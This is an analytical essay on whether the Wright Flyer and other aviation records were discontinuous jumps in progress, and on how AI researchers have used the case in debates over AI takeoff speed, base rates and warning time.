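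That study tracks the greatest height reached by any object people have sent up. The group found six discontinuities of more than ten years, none caused by an aeroplane. Balloons caused the two largest, of 1,032 years in 1784 and 1,693 years in 1803. These two are not among the project's large robust discontinuities, and the trend before them rests on rough estimates, including one for the debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280. The other four came from the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), two V-2 rockets, and small pellets that a rocket and explosive charges shot into space in 1957.

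Jeffrey Heninger later did the same analysis for the greatest height reached by a person. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), balloons hold the record for most of the period before the Second World War, and propeller aircraft hold it only from 1923 to 1927. Aeroplanes had climbed from 15 metres to about 11 kilometres in eighteen years, but nearly all of that rise was below the balloon record, so they took the lead without a discontinuity. Both kinds of craft then improved faster, and the record doubled to 22 kilometres by 1935. The only jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate was Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight in 1961, which equalled 23 years.

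Aeroplanes improved quickly throughout, but they caused a jump in only one of the two records, Atlantic speed and altitude. The difference came from how they qualified for each record.

### Distance flown

Speed and height were also poor measures of what the Wrights achieved. In 1903 Glenn Curtiss rode a motorcycle at 64 mph, and that October an experimental electric railcar near Berlin reached about 130 mph, four times the Flyer's airspeed. In 1901 Santos-Dumont's airship covered seven miles in half an hour, more than forty times the Flyer's best distance. The Flyer's advance was powered, controlled flight. Flight distance is a reasonable proxy for this, but an imperfect one, because an uncontrolled hop also covers distance.

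AI Impacts has not measured distance flown. Its index of case studies includes airspeed, altitude and Atlantic travel, but not distance. *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists around fifty suggestions that AI Impacts had investigated partly or not at all, and aviation is not among them. The nearest entry concerns the number of aircraft shot down per shell fired.

The records for piloted, engine-driven aeroplanes begin with Ader's Éole, which hopped about 165 feet (50 metres) in 1890, though some accounts give 185 feet. Maxim's biplane barely left its rails in 1894. The Wright Flyer's fourth and longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet. The Wright brothers' improved machine flew about 24 miles in October 1905. Wilbur flew 77 miles on 31 December 1908, and Henri Farman flew 146 miles in December 1909.

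The only usable record from before 1903 is Ader's hop of 165 feet, made without working controls. A single record doesn't establish a rate of progress, so anyone calculating one must assume a starting date, and the result depends on that date. If progress began from zero in 1880, Ader's hop implies a gain of 16.5 feet a year, and the Flyer's extra 687 feet, thirteen years later, is a moderate discontinuity of about 29 years. If progress began from zero in 1850, the yearly gain falls to 4.1 feet and the discontinuity is large, at about 153 years. Gustave Whitehead's claim to have flown in Connecticut in 1901 would add a second record, but witnesses contradicted one another and the documentation is poor.

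A broader metric adds data but shrinks or removes the Flyer's lead. Lilienthal's longest glides are generally put at about 250 metres (820 feet), although Wilbur credited him with a few of more than 1,000 feet. The Flyer was therefore at best about 30 feet ahead among piloted heavier-than-air machines. It was behind among engine-driven machines, since Langley's unmanned model had flown over half a mile in 1896. The Flyer has a clear lead only when the metric requires both an engine and a pilot. If the metric also requires control, the series begins with the Flyer, so there are no earlier flights to compare it with.

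The 1905 flight looks more dramatic, since it was 150 times as long as the best flight of 1903, less than two years earlier. If Ader's hop and the Flyer are taken as the past trend, it is a discontinuity of roughly 2,400 years on a linear fit and about 38 years on an exponential one. Neither figure is robust, because two points thirteen years apart, from different builders, make a very weak trend. The gain also came in steps, as the brothers had flown nearly three miles in 1904. Proportional progress slowed after 1905, and the record grew only sixfold by 1909.

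These figures fit a change in the rate of progress better than a single leap. The distance record barely changed for thirteen years, then grew faster than any earlier data would have suggested. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one relatively sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She cautioned that the pattern needed checking. The early flight data can establish that growth became much faster, but not whether the Flyer itself was above a trend.

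### How common jumps are, and how reliable the figures

Across the whole project, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities, caused by 63 events. Ten of those events, including the Atlantic flight of 1919, caused large robust discontinuities. On average, a trend had about one large robust discontinuity per thousand years.

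These frequencies are more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate, because the researchers chose trends that someone thought might contain a jump and did not try to draw a fair sample. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the base rate for all technologies as "extremely low". Grace wrote after the 2020 update that discontinuities had turned out more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The choice of metrics also affects the count. Four of the project's large robust discontinuities came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, and the flight of 1919 appears in two of them, once for passengers and once for military loads.

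AI Impacts used second-hand data, taking the airspeed records from Wikipedia without verifying them, and did not thoroughly verify its altitude records. It expects many minor errors across the project. Grace thought that more work might change one or two entries in the list of large robust events, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

Fitting the trends is a harder problem because it requires judgement, which better data would not remove. AI Impacts (2019) found no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated them as one straight line, but four, of 12 to 25 years, when it divided them into several lines. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates more steeply and fits the earlier warships better. This problem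 affects the Atlantic flight less than most cases, since few other curves would fit eighty years of steady steamship records, and an aeroplane four times as fast as the best liner would stand out against any of them.

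## What the case is said to show about AI, 2017 to 2026

The early flight records are too sparse to show whether the Flyer jumped above a trend, but writers on AI have drawn lessons from the case. Some cite the Wrights to argue that experts cannot foresee an invention, and others to argue that a new technology arrives abruptly or performs poorly at first.

### The fifty-year remark as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Wilbur's remark in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He was arguing against putting off safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, until AGI was visibly close. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of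 the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded to the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but an alarm makes it socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was close but nothing that would work like an alarm, because people would always be able to dispute the signs.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that important inventions very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists closest to them. He gave as examples Wilbur's forecast that flight was fifty years away and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Fermi oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky argued that a forecast of fifty years often means only "I don't see how to do it", which feels much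 the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two.

These examples are thin support for that claim, though it may be true. Wilbur's figure comes from his own recollection, seven years later, of something he said in a bad week. Fermi left a one-in-ten chance of success, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky picked both forecasts because they had turned out wrong. To find out how informative a builder's forecast of "fifty years" is, someone would have to compare how often builders make it two years before success with how often they make it when success really is fifty years off. If the two rates were equal, the forecast would carry no information. Wilbur's remark shows only that the first rate is not zero, and Langley, another builder, had been hopeful in 1897.

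The history of flight better supports another argument in the same essay, that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know rather than on what most people know. When Newcomb published his second article in October 1903, the Wrights had already solved the problem of control and built an engine. Newcomb could not have known how far they had got. The history only partly supports Yudkowsky's further claim that outsiders can rarely forecast such dates with confidence more than a year or two ahead. Nobody outside Dayton could have predicted a flight in December 1903, but Wells, reading published reports, had judged that an aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950.

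### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Flyer

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff. He had argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make, so when many people want something, someone will build the worse version first. Very powerful AI would therefore change the world before incredibly powerful AI existed. He expressed this as a prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

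Yudkowsky agreed that there are always forerunners, but did not think they have a proportionate share of the effect. He argued that a machine with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas may achieve nothing. He wrote that the Wrights had built prototypes before the Flyer, but not "prototypes that flew but 80% slower".

The Flyer could not have flown at a fifth of its speed, because its wings would have given only a twenty-fifth of the lift. Powered flight has a real threshold, and in that respect Yudkowsky's example is a good one. But speed is an odd measure of the earlier machines, each of which did part of the job quite well. The 1902 glider had no engine, but it had much the same control system as the Flyer, and its longest glide, about 620 feet, was nearly three-quarters as long as the Flyer's best flight. Langley's successful models had flown without a pilot.

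A week later Christiano asked for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology with such a sudden effect. Yudkowsky answered that from his point of view the Flyer was as good an example as the atomic bomb. Christiano replied that "you have to make the wright flyer much better before it's important", and that flying becomes more like an industry as it improves. He thought this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight. When people expect large returns from an invention, more of them look for it, they find the easy improvements early, and progress becomes smoother. He therefore expected jumps mainly in small, neglected fields, and AI was no longer one of those. Christiano was thinking of AI as an industry, while Yudkowsky was thinking of it as a single invention that could escape the ordinary economy once it worked.

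The record supports Christiano's first point. The Flyer's longest flight lasted 59 seconds, and a gust of wind wrecked the machine later the same day. No aeroplane crossed the Atlantic nonstop for another sixteen years. His explanation for the small number of inventors is less certain. The War Department gave Langley $50,000 to build a flying machine, and Maxim built a four-ton machine, so some people with money did expect a return. Others probably stayed away because they thought flight was impossible, or because Lilienthal had died flying.

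How broadly the field is defined also matters. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but many more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, someone can define the field narrowly enough to say that it was neglected, so Christiano's rule is useful only if he names the field in advance. He did so for AI, and expected progress to become less jumpy as the field grew. But he was not certain that takeoff would be gradual, and in a later comment he gave about a 30 per cent chance that output would double in one year without first doubling over four years.

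### Are first versions always weak?

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, objected to using the Flyer as a precedent at all. He argued that nothing in physics requires a first version to be weak, and that the effect of a prototype aeroplane, bomb or AGI depends on how flight, chain reactions or general intelligence works. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will one day make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. That person would do better to think about the physics, however roughly, than to study the modest beginnings of the telescope and the steam engine. He added that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans.

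Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, replied that history still provides a starting point. If one technology in twenty had made a sudden leap in its effects, someone who knew nothing else about a new technology should give it about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, and revise that figure on learning more. He compared this to the claim that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her house. The claim is unlikely because most people don't, but it becomes much more likely if Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween. For the bomb, "entirely new physics" would be a detail that raised the probability in the same way. Shah saw no equivalent for AI, because he did not think that general intelligence was different in kind from what neural networks already did.

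The Flyer cannot settle this disagreement because both methods give the right answer for it. Most first versions are poor, and a calculation from the physics would also have shown that a 12-horsepower machine barely able to lift one man could not carry freight. A useful test needs a case where physics predicts high performance, such as the laser. It had an enormous physical advantage over earlier lamps, yet the first one did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, according to Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*.

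Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed that the first version of a major technology is "almost always terrible". The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors trying to reach a milestone improve the one quality they need and sacrifice the rest. For example, builders who wanted a bomber to cross the ocean gave up its ability to carry bombs so that it could fly farther.

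Korzekwa named one clear exception, the atomic bomb. Its designers had strong reasons to make the first version useful, because the material was scarce and they were working in a hurry and in secret during a war. His account explains why nobody built a useless bomb first, while Bensinger's physics explains why a bomb could be so powerful.

These patterns are Korzekwa's impressions, not a count. He had not checked them rigorously, most of his cases began as candidates for discontinuities, and he put the chance that at least one pattern was mostly wrong at about 50 per cent. The patterns also give Christiano less support than they seem to, because a first version can be nearly useless and still be a very large jump on some metric. Korzekwa's poor first versions include Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight, which took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash-landing. AI Impacts found that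 the same flight was more than 350 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed.

Korzekwa also found that progress often speeds up after a first version appears. The Wrights went from 852 feet to 24 miles in less than two years. If AI follows the same pattern, a weak first system would give some warning, but perhaps not much.

### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

Bensinger and Shah were arguing about a base rate that nobody had measured well, and AI Impacts' trends were not a fair sample. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer one by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had made a discontinuous advance at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the advances big (24 per cent of the list), including the one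 in aviation.

He included aviation because the Wrights' progress had been "rapid and anomalous enough". In his notes he described them as more analytical and capable than anyone before them. This is a judgement about the inventors that involves no metric or earlier trend. He dated the jump to 1902, when the brothers had only a glider. That may be a slip, although the 1902 glider, with its working controls, was arguably the real advance.

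Sempere and AI Impacts do not contradict each other about the Flyer, because they were counting different things. AI Impacts excludes a metric's first move from zero, since every metric makes one. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is uninteresting even though it amounts to infinitely many years of progress. Powered, controlled flight also went from none to some in 1903, so AI Impacts could not count it as a big discontinuity, though Sempere could.

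AI Impacts considered whether a technology might begin at a high level on a metric that mattered, using the aeroplane as an example. The first one did not go far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide from the start, though nobody cared about width. AI Impacts argued that if a new machine did begin high on something important, some broader and older metric should jump as well. The Flyer caused no such jump, since it set no record for the speed or distance people could travel. On this argument, an AGI that began high would show up as a sudden rise in something like the ability to make money.

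The two projects overlapped on eight technologies. A commenter familiar with AI Impacts' work noted that Sempere had marked seven of these as plausibly big discontinuities, and that AI Impacts had found large, robust ones in three. Sempere had guessed that about a third of his twelve would survive closer study, which leaves four in fifty, or 8 per cent. He then raised the figure to about 30 per cent for AI, in a way he said was not principled.

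Shah accepted 24 per cent as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but he thought it much too high for AI. The question there was about a jump at one particular point, around human-level ability, and a far bigger jump than most of Sempere's examples. Many people had also been working on AI for decades, which made easy discoveries less likely. He called the aviation case "pretty irrelevant" because the Flyer had little effect on anything people cared about and few people had been trying to build an aeroplane. He did expect particular AI abilities to appear suddenly, such as arithmetic in language models.

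### Engine power and the date of flight

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on forecasting AI, was more hopeful about prediction. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he argued that someone in the late nineteenth century could have forecast the decade of flight by tracking a single number, engine power per unit of weight. He guessed that aeroplanes had arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle on this measure, then looked up the Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on earlier engines, which showed the ratio rising towards that level. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment had determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

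The matching level is partly a coincidence. The power an aeroplane needs depends on its own design:

power needed = weight × speed ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

The Flyer and its pilot weighed about 750 pounds and flew at 31 mph, or 45 feet per second. If its wings gave seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag, and its propellers passed on three-quarters of the engine's power, it needed about 12 horsepower, roughly what it had. With wings half as efficient, it would have needed 24. Better wings and propellers therefore reduced the engine power needed, and the brothers had developed theirs using the wind tunnel.

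Other machines of the period had far more power for their weight. The figures below are approximate, and the weights include fuel and crew.

| Machine | Engine (hp) | Weight (lb) | Hp per 100 lb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim's biplane, 1894 | 360 | 8,000 | 4.5 | Left its rails and crashed |
| Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | 52 | 750 | 6.9 | Fell into the river twice |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 12 | 750 | 1.6 | Flew 852 feet under control |
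| Santos-Dumont's aeroplane, 1906 | 50 | 660 | 7.6 | Flew about 720 feet |

Power did not decide who succeeded in 1903, since Langley had more than four times the Wrights' power in a machine of the same weight. Maxim had enough power to lift off in 1894. In 1901 Wilbur said that a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough, and the Flyer's engine, at 12 horsepower and about 180 pounds, had nearly the same ratio of power to weight. The brothers spent the two years in between working on control and the shape of the wings.

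Kokotajlo treated flight control as a problem that inventors were bound to solve soon after they had the engines. Santos-Dumont's flight is some evidence for this. His aeroplane was crude and he had much poorer control than the Wrights, but with a 50-horsepower engine he flew only three years after them. Plentiful power made a good design less necessary. Kokotajlo did not claim that enough power makes any design work, so Langley's crashes are consistent with his view. His rule gives the right decade, though barely if we count from Maxim, and it would have been little help in predicting the year.

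For AI, Kokotajlo proposed that the corresponding milestone is being able to train a neural network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. After that, he suggested, working out the remaining details might take only a few years. By one common estimate the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs passed that figure in 2022. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of thousands, and Kokotajlo deliberately left the milestone vague, so it is hard to say when those few years began. He called flight weak evidence and wanted someone to study other inventions that have a counterpart in nature. Flight may be unusually easy, since insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs all evolved it separately, while human-level intelligence evolved once.

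### Would AI Impacts' method detect a jump in AI?

One AI case in the 2021 debate comes close to AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. Christiano estimated that programs for the board game Go had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, a discontinuity of 11 years. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano estimated the discontinuity at about ten years. He thought the case fitted his view, because few people had put much effort into Go before DeepMind did.

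On a broader measure of AI, a new record could look impressive and still represent far less than ten years of progress at the previous rate. If an index combining many tests has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model beats the record by 5 points, the gain is worth at most 5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years of progress, or about four months. Such an index would also hide sudden gains in single skills, because it averages them with everything else.

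A threshold of ten years can also miss a large change in the rate of progress. Suppose AI began to improve seven times as fast as before, a change about as large as the one in the airspeed record after 1956. A new record three months after the last would then represent 21 months of progress at the old rate, putting it 18 months ahead of the old trend. To be ten years ahead, a record would have to come 20 months after the last. A company that releases a better model every few months could therefore keep up this pace indefinitely without producing a moderate discontinuity.

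The amount of progress made in ten years also varies greatly between fields. Atlantic liners before 1909 gained about two knots in ten years. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and ten years at that rate would multiply it about 40 billion times. In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one commenter imagined a secret government project that spent a trillion dollars on an AI system when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That system would have been ten thousand times as expensive, but its sudden appearance would have counted as a discontinuity of slightly less than four years.

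The threshold is reasonable for AI Impacts' original purpose of comparing technologies across centuries, where a lower one would pick up a lot of noise, but it is a poor guide to how much warning people will have about AI. Governments and companies need roughly the same number of months to react however fast the field is moving, and a jump of two or three years' progress could leave them almost no time. To estimate warning time, it would be better to compare the size of a jump with the time needed to respond, and to track changes in the rate of progress separately.
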